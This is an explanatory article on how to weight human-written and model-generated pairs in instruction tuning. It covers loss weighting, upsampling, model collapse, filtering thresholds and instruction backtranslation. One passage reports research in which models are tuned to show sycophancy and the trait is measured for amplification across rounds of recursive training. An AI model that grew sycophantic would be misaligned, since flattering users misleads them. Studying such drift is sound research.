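# Weighting human-written and model-generated data in instruction tuning

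## Human pairs, generated pairs and how their weights enter training

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow requests. It starts from a base model, which developers have trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model can continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question. It may instead produce more questions, because some text continues that way. Developers therefore collect instructions paired with suitable answers and train the base model further on these pairs.

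For each pair the model reads the instruction and predicts the answer token by token. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, a survey of the field, give the usual form, which in words is:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log P(answer token | instruction, earlier answer tokens)

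The sum runs over every answer token of every pair and excludes instruction tokens. T is the number of answer tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes this convention as a weight of zero on the prompt and one on the response. It proposes other weights, but zero and one remain the default. The model therefore learns to reproduce answers given instructions, and the loss depends more directly on who wrote the answer than on who wrote the instruction.

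Writing pairs by hand is laborious, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a growing trend towards generating them with models. Practice still varies widely. The training set for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models, has 77,574 instructions. People wrote or adapted just under half of them, language models generated 7.3%, and the rest were converted from older structured datasets. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on more than seven million samples, and other models generated the answers in most of the datasets its report describes.

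### Which part of a pair is human

In a human seed pair, people wrote both the instruction and the answer. In a generated pair, a model wrote at least one of them, and it matters which part the model wrote and which model was used.

A self-generated pair comes from the model being trained or from its predecessor. In Self-Instruct, a model reads a few sample tasks, writes similar new instructions and then answers them. For example, it might write "Suggest three uses for an empty jam jar" and then list three. The model writes both the instruction and the answer, but people wrote the sample tasks.

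The answer in a distilled pair comes from a different model, usually a stronger one. The financial data in *Nemotron 3 Super*, for example, began with 565 questions that experts had written about company filings. The developers expanded these to cover the S&P 500 companies and the years 2019 to 2024, and had one model rephrase the questions and draft five answers to each. A larger model picked the best of the five. After filtering, 366,243 pairs remained, about 650 for every expert question. Humans supplied the question patterns and the filings, but a model worded the answers.

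Backtranslation instead takes text that a person wrote and has a model write the instruction that the text would answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started from web pages. For a page describing the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts of diamond, their model generated the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." Counting backtranslated pairs as "generated" is correct but can mislead, because the loss covers only the answer, so every token these pairs train the model to produce is human-written.

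Some pairs fit more than one of these types. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, let the model under training write the instructions and use a stronger outside model to check and label the answers. They call this self-improvement, though one might call it distillation based on the answers alone. Their term has some support in the literature. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement to allow outside teachers and verifiers, provided the loop runs without continuing human supervision. Because the term can cover answers from an outside model, it is worth checking who wrote them in any study that uses it.

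### Share, sampling rate and loss weight

With two sources of data, a developer can write the training loss as a weighted sum:

L = w · L_human + (1 − w) · L_generated

L_human is the average loss on the human data, L_generated is the average loss on the generated data, and the source weight w is between 0 and 1. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) studies a loss of this form, where "surrogate" covers any cheaper substitute for real data, including model output. The paper uses α for the weight on the surrogate data, so w = 1 − α.

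A developer who simply pools the two sources has also set w, perhaps without noticing. With n human examples and m generated ones, pooling gives w = n/(n + m). Jain and colleagues show the cost in about the simplest problem there is, estimating the mean of a distribution in d dimensions. If the two sources have means a distance D apart, the expected error of the pooled estimate is

(m/(n + m))² · D² + d/(n + m)

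More surrogate data reduces the second term, which is noise, but increases the first, which is bias. As the amount of surrogate data grows without limit, the estimate becomes only as good as one from surrogate data alone. If w is set separately, the amount of data no longer determines how much it counts. There are other formulas for choosing w.

Three quantities are easy to confuse when weighting human and generated pairs. The share is the fraction of pairs in the dataset that are human-written. The sampling rate is the probability that the next training example is human-written. The loss weight is a multiplier on an example's loss after it has been sampled. By default, the sampling rate equals the share and the loss weight is 1, which is presumably why people speak of "the ratio" as if it were a single quantity.

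Li and colleagues had 3,200 human seed pairs and, in their most strictly selected set, 41,821 backtranslated pairs. The size ratio k is 3,200/41,821, or about 0.077, and human pairs are 7.1% of the total. For human pairs to make up half of the training examples, a developer would have to show each one about 13 times as often as a backtranslated pair (41,821/3,200 ≈ 13.1). The developer could instead keep the sampling unchanged and multiply the loss on each human pair by about 13. If every example otherwise counts equally, both methods give w = ½.

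Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that showing examples more often and weighting their loss more heavily are equivalent when every training step uses the whole dataset. In practice, training uses small random batches, and the two methods differ. In a batch of 32 drawn from the backtranslation data at its natural rate, about two pairs would be human, and roughly one batch in eleven would contain none. Multiplying the loss on human pairs by thirteen would therefore make their influence vary widely from batch to batch, whereas upsampling them by the same factor would put about 16 in each batch.

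*Upsample or Upweight?* measured translation models trained on one large language pair and one small one. The gradient is the direction and size of the model update computed from a batch, and the variance of its size between batches was 2.25 with loss weights and 0.62 with upsampling. Upsampling also converged faster, but it overfitted the small source more readily, fitting the repeated examples at the expense of new ones. Given enough steps, the two methods reached the same validation loss. These numbers should not be carried over to instruction tuning, but the mechanism should still apply because it depends on how batches are filled. Making thirteen passes over the same 3,200 answers for every pass over the rest could therefore cause overfitting.

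### Longer answers take a larger share

Fixing the sampling rate and the multiplier does not determine w, because answers differ in length. The standard loss averages over tokens, so an answer of 600 tokens counts three times as much as one of 200. Generated answers tend to be longer. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), model responses averaged 243.2 in length and human responses 78.5. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the human responses would supply about 24% of the answer text.

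Let p be the sampling rate for human pairs, a the multiplier on their loss, and h and g the mean lengths of human and generated answers. Under a token average,

w = p·a·h / (p·a·h + (1 − p)·g)

and if each pair counts equally instead, h and g drop out. There is a middle course, too. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) weights each example by its token count raised to a power: one gives the token average, zero treats all examples alike, and one half, which its developers use in the stage with the longest inputs, makes an example count by the square root of its length. In the backtranslation data the human answers average 1,072 characters and the backtranslated ones 1,663. Taking characters as a stand-in for tokens, and treating all answers from a source as equally long, the same 45,021 pairs give three different source weights:

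| What counts equally | w with no reweighting | Factor on each human pair to reach w = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair | 7.1% | 13 |
| Square root of length | 5.8% | 16 |
| Each token | 4.7% | 20 |

Developers have changed this setting on purpose. A single stage of tuning had hurt *Nemotron 3 Super* on tasks with long inputs and short outputs, so its developers used two stages. The first averaged the loss over tokens, and the second averaged it within each conversation before averaging across conversations, so that long outputs could no longer dominate. The setting can also change by accident. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for this kind of training, describes a fault in a widely used software library that moved the loss from counting each token equally towards counting each example equally when a developer split a large batch to save memory. In a mixed dataset, that would shift the balance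 between human and generated data without any change to the data.

### One round or many

Everything so far concerns a single round of tuning, with one training run on a fixed dataset. In recursive training, the model from one round helps produce the data for the next. A mistake in a generated pair can do only limited harm in one round, but over many rounds a model may learn the mistake and reproduce it in the data used to train later models.

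What happens to old data between rounds defines the regime. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives the two standard cases for a single model, complete replacement and accumulation, which *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) had earlier compared. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, analyse a regime in which new human data arrive every round. Suppose there are n human pairs to begin with and each round generates m more:

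| Regime | Training data after t rounds of generation | Human share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | The latest m generated pairs | 0 |
| Accumulate | The original n, plus all tm generated pairs | n/(n + tm) |
| Fresh data | n new human pairs, plus the latest m | n/(n + m) |

Accumulating data across rounds keeps every human pair, but the human share still falls towards zero. With the backtranslation numbers, it would be 1.5% after five rounds. He and colleagues also describe a variant that keeps the original human set and adds only the latest generated batch. This holds the human share constant, but the human examples never change. They point out that when all generated data descend from one fixed human sample, the data cannot contain more information than that sample. This argument does not apply to distilled answers or outside verifiers, which add information from elsewhere.

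Studies also differ in which model each round starts from. Luo and colleagues accumulate data and restart from the same base model each round. In the supervised experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) also restart from the initial model but replace the data each round, so one round affects the next only through the generated text. In separate experiments that train on preferences between answers, they continue from the previous model's weights.

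### What "destabilise" can mean

The claim that too much generated data destabilises training is hard to test until one knows which failure it refers to.

It may mean that the loss jumps about or fails to settle within a run. The cause can be unrelated to who wrote the data. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces part of the variability in one training loss to a bug that averaged the averages of small batches without accounting for how many tokens each contained. Fixing the bug made the loss steadier.

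People more often mean that quality falls from round to round, which is roughly what "model collapse" refers to. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, including any rise in error on real data, error that grows without bound, and the loss of rare cases. Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. In one experiment they discuss, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but another group, looking at the same figure, said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Among the studies of recursive training above, Luo and colleagues use "collapse" to mean a fall in performance on held-out tests, while He and colleagues use it to mean an estimation error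 that stays above some fixed level over many rounds, however large the samples.

The last kind of instability is drift in behaviour. Roe and colleagues first tune a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then have another model score how strongly each later generation shows it, on a scale up to 100. They classify runs as amplifying, decaying or maintaining the trait. A run counts as amplifying if its score in the fourth round or later is at least 15 points above the first tuned model's. A model could drift in this way while its loss curve stayed smooth and its test scores held steady, so evidence about one kind of instability is weak evidence about the others.

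### Three views on the weight

One view is that human data should get most of the weight, even when there are few human pairs, because they tie the model to what people actually write and want. A second view, based on results such as the instruction backtranslation experiments, is that the human share matters much less than which generated pairs a developer keeps. A third view is that neither source should get a fixed preference, and that a developer should tune the weight w on held-out human data or calculate it from the size and quality of the two sources.

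## The case for giving human data most of the weight

Two arguments support weighting human-written pairs heavily. First, a model-generated pair can contain no more information about what people want than the model that generated it has. Second, that model's errors can build up when later models learn from its output. Unlike the first problem, this one requires repeated rounds of training on generated data.

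### What a generated pair can tell a model about people

People want certain things from an assistant. A generator learns something about those wants from human writing, and then it writes pairs. If the pairs depend on people's wants only through the generator, information theory sets a limit called the data-processing inequality:

I(wants; pairs) ≤ I(wants; generator)

Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. For example, suppose a clinic wants its assistant to answer questions about opening hours, but to answer any question about a child's fever with the nurse's phone number. A generator without access to this rule could produce a million sensible answers about fevers without revealing it, while a single human-written seed pair could reveal it.

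The limit may be quite high, since a large generator has learned from far more human writing than a few thousand seed pairs contain. Deriving a weight from the inequality also requires assuming that the generator's mistakes are systematic, so that most of its pairs share them. In the mean-estimation problem of Jain and colleagues, where the two sources have means a distance D apart, giving human data a weight of w leaves a squared bias of (1 − w)²D². At a weight of 7.1%, which pooling gave in the backtranslation data, 86% of D² would remain. At 50%, 25% would remain, and at 90%, 1%. A high w makes the estimate noisier because it relies on fewer examples, so the argument works best when D is large and the human set is not tiny.

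### How rare cases disappear

The best-known version of the argument about errors building up comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which first circulated in 2023. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models produces output that pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has far less variance.

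"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" names three sources of error: samples are finite, a model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. It treats finite samples as the main source, and the error they cause is simple enough to work out by hand.

If one request in 1,000 is in Welsh and a developer collects 1,000 requests, the chance that none is in Welsh is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model that copied the frequencies in a sample with no Welsh would give Welsh a probability of zero. It would never write a Welsh request, and neither would any model that learned only from its output. If the sample contains exactly one Welsh request, which is also about 37% likely, the model has the right frequency, but its own sample of 1,000 has the same 37% chance of containing none. If the sample contains three, the model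 would write Welsh requests three times too often, though later models trained only on its output could still lose Welsh.

Averaged over many runs, the frequency of Welsh stays at one in 1,000. But it reaches zero in more and more runs, and once it does, it stays there. Shumailov and colleagues show that the process ends with a sample that repeats a single value. The chance that a given value is the one left equals its original frequency, which is one in 1,000 for Welsh.

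How long this takes depends on how often an item occurs in the human data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that an item with λ occurrences survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). A sharper version of their bound replaces 1/k with a number g_k, which starts at 1 and follows g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k). For rare items in a large dataset, with every generation the same size as the original, it gives roughly these chances of survival:

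| Occurrences in the human data | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

The bound was close to the actual value when Suresh and colleagues repeatedly trained simple word-sequence models that produced a million tokens in each generation. Their conclusion that forgetting takes a long time is fair for common items. But an item with a single example has more than a one-in-three chance of vanishing in the first generation, and a set of a few thousand seed pairs probably contains many kinds of request that occur only once.

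### The Gaussian example

The same process can narrow a continuous distribution. Take a Gaussian, the bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n samples, fit a new Gaussian to them, discard the samples, draw n more from the fitted curve and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, the value that makes the observed samples most probable, is the average squared distance from the sample mean:

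σ̂² = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean x̄ than to the true mean μ. Their average squared distance from μ equals σ̂² + (x̄ − μ)². That total has an expected value of σ², and the last term has an expected value of σ²/n. Subtracting gives the standard result, which Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, recover for the first generation:

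E[σ̂²] = (1 − 1/n) · σ²

Each generation starts from the variance left by the last, so the expected variance after t generations of n samples each is (1 − 1/n)^t · σ². With 100 samples per generation, 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original variance remains after 100 generations, and the standard deviation is about 60% of its original value. If the mean had not moved, a value that was originally two standard deviations from it would now be 3.3 away, and the frequency of values at least that extreme would have fallen from about one in 22 to about one in 1,000.

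The average understates how much variance a typical run loses. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a few runs that stay wide raise the average, while the median run keeps only about 13% of its original variance. Correcting the estimator does not solve the problem, for the same reason. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant across generations, but Suresh and colleagues and Shumailov and colleagues both prove that the variance in an individual run still tends to zero.

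The loss of variance depends heavily on sample size, though. With 10,000 samples per generation, 99% of the expected variance would remain after 100 generations. Suresh and colleagues estimate that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to sample size. *Context Collapse* (2026) adds that the variance never reaches zero if the number of samples grows faster than linearly from one generation to the next. This particular error is a minor concern for a developer who runs five rounds with tens of thousands of pairs in each.

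Larger samples do not fix every error in the loop. A model too simple for its data remains too simple however much data it gets. Biased selection is another problem. In simulations with 100 to 500 samples per generation, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found that variance shrank quickly at every sample size when a biased rule chose which generated samples to keep. Developers of instruction data nearly always select which examples to keep, so these simulations seem closer to their practice than the plain Gaussian loop, although the harm depends on how the selection is biased.

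### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested the loop on a language model. They used Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters and was very small even at the time, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, fine-tuned the model on them, and then had it continue each block for another 64 tokens. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset the same size as the original. They ran this process for nine generations and repeated the whole experiment five times.

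Training OPT-125m on real Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

In one version, each model trained for five epochs, or passes over its data, and no original text was kept after the first round. Shumailov and colleagues report "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". These figures must be the size of the loss rather than a rise from 20 to 28, because the model trained on real text already had a perplexity of 34 and they plot the later generations on a scale from 35 to 60. Even the worst of these models was far better than the untuned one.

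The other version kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation and trained for ten epochs. The paper describes the damage as minor, and the plot for this version runs only from 32 to 42. The number of epochs had also doubled, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the retained text.

Later generations of the model produced more text that the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also a growing number of sequences that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. To test whether repetition had caused the decline, the researchers penalised it in a further experiment, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

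The decline was probably faster because the models generated their continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence instead of sampling at random. Beam search passes over unlikely continuations even when the model has learned their frequencies correctly, whereas rare values in the Gaussian example disappear by chance.

### Few developers discard all their human data

The first reply to this work is that it studies an extreme case. Shumailov and colleagues include a term for the share of original data in each generation, but they set it to zero in their theorem. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues call the assumption that new output replaces all earlier data "likely unrealistic", because nobody deletes the existing internet whenever a new model comes out. The reply applies at least as well to instruction tuning, because human seed pairs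 are a small file that someone paid for and that costs almost nothing to keep.

Models can collapse when they are repeatedly tuned only on generated answers. Kazdan and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on a set of about 12,500 instruction examples. When they trained only on the latest generated answers, the models' loss on real answers kept rising, so neither a larger model nor an instruction format prevented collapse. Keeping the earlier data in the training set did prevent it. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) likewise describes keeping a fraction of the human data as a simple mitigation.

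Someone who favours human data can accept all this and still argue that a larger human share speeds up convergence. Turgeman and Tirer study a pool that grows each round by some new human samples and some generated ones, without labels to tell them apart. Any fixed human share above zero eventually leads to the right Gaussian. If less than half of each new batch is generated, the estimated mean approaches the true one at the best possible rate. Above half, convergence slows, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the generated share approaches one.

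This is almost the only theoretical result here that supports giving human data most of the weight rather than just some of it. But it assumes new human data in every round, which a developer with one fixed set of seed pairs does not have.

### Replacing human examples in a single round

An experiment without recursion gives better support for human data. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) studied fact verification, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and question answering based on a passage, using four datasets for each task. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo passages from the datasets and a few human examples, and had it generate new claims with labels or new questions with answers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on training sets of constant size, replacing more and more of the human examples with generated ones, and always tested it on human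 examples.

On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until 90% of the human examples had been replaced with generated ones, then fell steeply. Further tests used training sets of 5,000 examples, or 500 for the smallest dataset, with generated shares of 95%, 97.5% and 100%. In a set of 5,000, having 125 human examples rather than none reliably improved performance.

Human data still helped when Ashok and May trained on some fact-verification datasets and tested on another, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from quirks shared by human training and test examples in the same dataset. The pattern also held with other generators, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, although the number of human examples needed may differ between languages.

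The study did not establish why this happens. The generated claims contained fewer duplicates than the human ones, so a lack of variety is an unlikely explanation. The generated examples did copy more of their wording from the passages, whereas people rephrased. Comparing the mistakes of models trained only on human data with those of models trained only on generated data produced no general lesson.

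Ashok and May also asked how many generated examples it would take to match 200 human ones. They trained on generated sets of various sizes and fitted a curve, y = a₀ + a₁ log x, to performance y against size x. They then added 200 human examples to a generated set and read off the curve how large a purely generated set would have to be to do as well. The medians, with the last column dividing by 200, are:

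| Dataset | Extra generated examples to match 200 human ones | Per human example |
|---|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA (questions on stories) | 36,901 | 185 |
| WANLI (claims) | 16,905 | 85 |
| ROPES (questions needing reasoning) | 6,006 | 30 |
| FEVER (claims) | 237 | 1.2 |

The spread is partly a product of the method. If 200 human examples raise performance by Δ, matching that gain with generated data alone requires a set exp(Δ/a₁) times as large. Where the curve has nearly flattened, a₁ is small, so even a slight gain equates to an enormous number of generated examples. For FairyTaleQA the mean is 281,951, more than seven times the median. Ashok and May advise against reading such figures literally, and suggest that human data may allow a level of performance that no amount of generated data can reach.

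These results support the premise that human examples contain something the generated ones lack, but they do not show that human data should get most of the weight. With a 10% human share, the models did nearly as well as with all-human data, which is hard to explain if human examples need to dominate training. However, Ashok and May varied only the share and did not test whether counting each of the last 125 human examples ten or twenty times would have helped more.

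### Later tests, and the price of human data

*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) fine-tuned classifiers in many languages on up to 400 human-written or generated examples. The two sources did about equally well up to 100 examples. Beyond that, human data kept improving the classifiers while the gains from generated data began to level off. At 400 examples, the gap reached 10% in languages with little or moderate amounts of available text and 5% in languages with the most. Human data also led to significantly fewer failed training runs and made results less sensitive to the training settings. This is direct evidence that generated data can make training less stable, though it comes from very small training sets and from classification, not open-ended answers.

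The other study, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), compares human and generated data on a fixed budget. It estimates that a human-annotated example costs about $1.30, and a generated one about one cent for general helpfulness or two cents for summarisation. Each example has a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on the preferred answers and then on the comparisons. For general helpfulness, one human example costs as much as about 130 generated ones. If that ratio holds for other kinds of task, FairyTaleQA is the only one of the four datasets above for which human data would be worth buying.

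Between $100 and $1,000, human data never beat generated data at equal cost. The gains from generated data levelled off within a few hundred dollars. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to quality, since one 8-billion-parameter model wrote every example and one other model labelled them all. The information argument predicts this kind of levelling off. Human data kept improving the models, but it passed the best generated result only at $13,000, and then only on helpfulness for two of the three models.

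Training on a small amount of human data could make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of its summarisation comparisons before any training and 20% after training on 230 human examples. It took about 6,000 examples to get back to 41%. One widely used human dataset also gave much worse results than another, even after the researchers removed duplicates and restricted it to relevant topics.

Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures of human and generated data, spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data. Generated examples are so cheap that human examples still made up only about 13% to 44% of the helpfulness set. Averaged over two runs, the mixtures generally did worse than the better of the two pure sources. On summarisation with Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, they won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for generated data alone.

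This looks at odds with the finding that 125 human examples improve an otherwise generated set. Part of the difference may come from how the models were tested. Ashok and May scored their models against human labels and answers. Banerjee and colleagues had a language model choose between each response and a human-preferred reference, and such a judge may favour text that resembles a model's. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task, and the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest bias towards generated style.

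## The case that selection matters more than the human share

A developer can choose which generated pairs to include, but the argument for weighting human data heavily takes those pairs as given and concerns only how much they should count. In the mean-estimation problem, raising the human weight from 7.1% to 50% cut the squared bias to 25% of D², the squared distance between the two sources. If the developer instead discarded enough bad generated examples to halve the distance between the sources, the squared bias would fall to 22% of the original D², with the human weight still at 7.1%. People who favour selection therefore care much less about who wrote a pair than about whether it is correct, useful and adds something the other pairs lack.

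The data-processing inequality does not rule this out. It applied because the generated pairs depended on people's wants only through the generator. A filter with its own knowledge of those wants raises the limit:

I(wants; kept pairs) ≤ I(wants; generator and filter together)

A clinic may want every question about a child's fever to go to its nurse. A generator that was not given this rule will still sometimes tell the parent to call a nurse, if the batch of answers is large enough. By keeping those answers and discarding the others, a receptionist can add the rule to the dataset without writing anything. Filtering is unlikely to add the nurse's phone number, because a filter can only keep what a generator has produced, and a generator is unlikely to generate the correct number.

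### Instruction backtranslation

The classic example is instruction backtranslation by Li and colleagues, although the LLaMA models they used are long out of date. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,200 human seed pairs in reverse, so that it predicted the instruction from the answer. They then used this backward model to write an instruction for each of 502,133 passages, which they had cut from web pages at the headings.

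Many of the resulting pairs were poor, because the web text varied in quality and the instructions did not always fit it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on the seed pairs to generate responses from instructions, then prompted it to rate each candidate on a five-point scale. They trained a better model on the seed pairs plus the top-rated candidates, used it to rate all the candidates again, and trained the final model on the second selection. A threshold of 4 kept 39% of the candidates, and a threshold of 4.5 kept 8%, the set of 41,821 pairs. Instructions in this set averaged 115 characters, compared with 352 in the whole pool and 148 in the seed data.

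Li and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models by having GPT-4 compare their answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Adding more backtranslated pairs brought no improvement without selection, but with it the win rate kept rising as the set grew. When they fitted win rate against the logarithm of the number of examples, the slope was 6.95 for their data and 4.43 for human pairs from Open Assistant, the source of their seed pairs. Each doubling of their data therefore added about 1.6 times as many percentage points as doubling the human data.

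At 33 billion parameters, their model won 79.8% of its comparisons. A model tuned on 161,000 annotated examples from Open Assistant won 55.0%, and Guanaco, tuned on 9,000 examples from the same source, won 66.0%. The gap between the two models tuned on Open Assistant data suggests that human data needs selecting too, although their training recipes also differed, so the number of examples may not explain it.

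A model could improve itself by grading its own training data because people had written the answers, so the grader did not have to supply any knowledge. It only had to raise the proportion of passages that made sense as answers. Li and colleagues checked the grader on 250 examples, of which a fifth were good, and found that its precision was not very high, though it improved in the second round.

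### What the seed pairs and source tags added

Li and colleagues also trained models without the seed pairs. Training on more unselected backtranslated pairs did not improve the answers and sometimes made them worse. Training on more selected pairs did improve them, but the selected pairs alone did no better than the human seed pairs alone. Combining the selected pairs with the seed pairs gave much better results than the seed pairs alone. The researchers explain that the seed pairs resemble the answers an assistant should give, while the web text covers a wider range of subjects.

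This result counts against the view that good selection makes human pairs unnecessary. It is weaker evidence against the claim that their share hardly matters, since they made up only 7% of the combined set. The experiment did not vary the weight on those pairs, so a larger weight might have worked even better.

The combined training also used source tags. Li and colleagues added the sentence "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." to each seed pair and "Answer with knowledge from web search." to each backtranslated pair. They then compared models with and without the tags:

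| Tags during training | Tags when answering test prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both | 66.5% |
| Yes | Seed tag only | 62.7% |
| Yes | None | 62.7% |
| No | None | 60.0% |

Tags might reduce the need for a high human weight, because a model that can tell the sources apart can learn the assistant style from one and facts from the other. If that were the whole explanation, the seed tag alone should have worked best at test time. It did no better than no tag, and the best result came from a combination of tags the model had never seen in training. Each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so if we treat the runs as independent, the gap between the top and bottom rows is only about one and a half times its own standard error. Tags take almost no effort to add, but these results are weak evidence that they help.

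### How good a filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how much error a filter can tolerate when a model is learning to sort examples into two classes. Suppose the generator gives a fraction p of the examples the wrong label. The filter keeps a correctly labelled example with probability φ and a wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. Correct labels form the majority of what remains if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which rearranges to:

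p < p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on filtered examples becomes perfect if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below a threshold, and gets everything wrong if the share is above it. The threshold is 50% with no filter, and 80% with a filter that keeps 80% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones. If 700 of every 1,000 labels were wrong, this filter would keep 240 correct labels and 140 wrong ones, and the classifier would learn the right rule.

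Only the ratio between the share of wrong labels a filter keeps and the share of correct labels it keeps matters here. Given enough data, a filter that kept 8% of the correct labels and 2% of the wrong ones would work as well as one that kept more of both in the same ratio. This is the best theoretical argument for pairing cheap generation with strict selection, since a developer can always generate more. The argument assumes that the surviving examples still cover the whole task, but a strict filter could keep only easy cases.

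Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a harder task by training a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%. An outside filter helps most in cases like this, where a model can often produce a correct answer but its own probabilities don't reliably identify it.

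They then trained new models on this model's first answers. Ten million unfiltered answers, 50 times the original amount of data, produced a worse model than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. Imperfect filters that kept every correct answer and some wrong ones began to beat the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which means they discarded a little under half of the wrong answers. The formula is stricter and would require discarding at least three quarters of the wrong answers from a generator that is wrong about 80% of the time. One possible reason is that wrong answers in a two-class problem all agree, while wrong eigenvalues are scattered.

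### Weak filters

A news article has no single correct summary, and choosing a filter for summaries turned out to be hard. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. They had the fine-tuned model summarise all the articles, kept some of its summaries, and fine-tuned Llama-2 again on those.

Choosing the generated summaries that shared the most words with the human ones worked best. Training on the top eighth gave better results than training on the entire human-written set. This is weaker evidence for generated data than it seems, because the filter compared every generated summary with a human one and so used all the human data it was supposed to replace. The final test also measured word overlap with human summaries, the same quantity the filter selected for.

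A fine-tuned Llama-3 model, a more realistic filter, wrote better summaries than the generator but selected training examples about as well as random choice. Selecting the summaries to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability worked better, and the resulting model beat the generator. Feng and colleagues explain that p* depends on both the filter's ability and how its judgements relate to the generator's errors. Llama-2 also tended to pick examples that were easy to learn from, and the larger pool included articles it had not trained on. A developer cannot assume that a stronger model will be better at selecting from a weaker one's output. The researchers suggest estimating p* before training, which requires some trusted answers to check against.

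More data can also do harm when the filter is weak. In simulations of the two-class problem, the classifier trained with one weak filter did best at around 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more.

In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of weakness, an outside labeller who may often be wrong. A model attempts every training prompt several times, and an exact check keeps the correct answers. Prompts with no correct answer go to the labeller, who needs to be right on only a fixed fraction β of them. The labeller's answers go into the training data unchecked. If β is 10%, the set of unsolved prompts shrinks by at least a tenth each round, and after 44 rounds less than 1% of the original set remains. Amin and colleagues proved that the model ends up answering nearly all the training prompts correctly for any β above zero.

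The proof assumes a model that fits its training data perfectly and a labeller whose success rate never drops, even when only the hardest prompts are left. The researchers defend the second assumption by pointing out that a labeller can spend more effort on each prompt as the number falls, or correct the model's nearly right attempts. They tested the procedure by tuning Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 7,000 school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K:

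| Training data | Rounds | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.9% |
| All of the model's own answers | 5 | 15.3% |
| Human-written solutions | 1 | 36.9% |
| Only the model's correct answers | 5 | 37.1% |
| Correct answers plus outside answers | 5 | 44.6% |
| The same, but half the outside answers are wrong | 5 | 43.8% |

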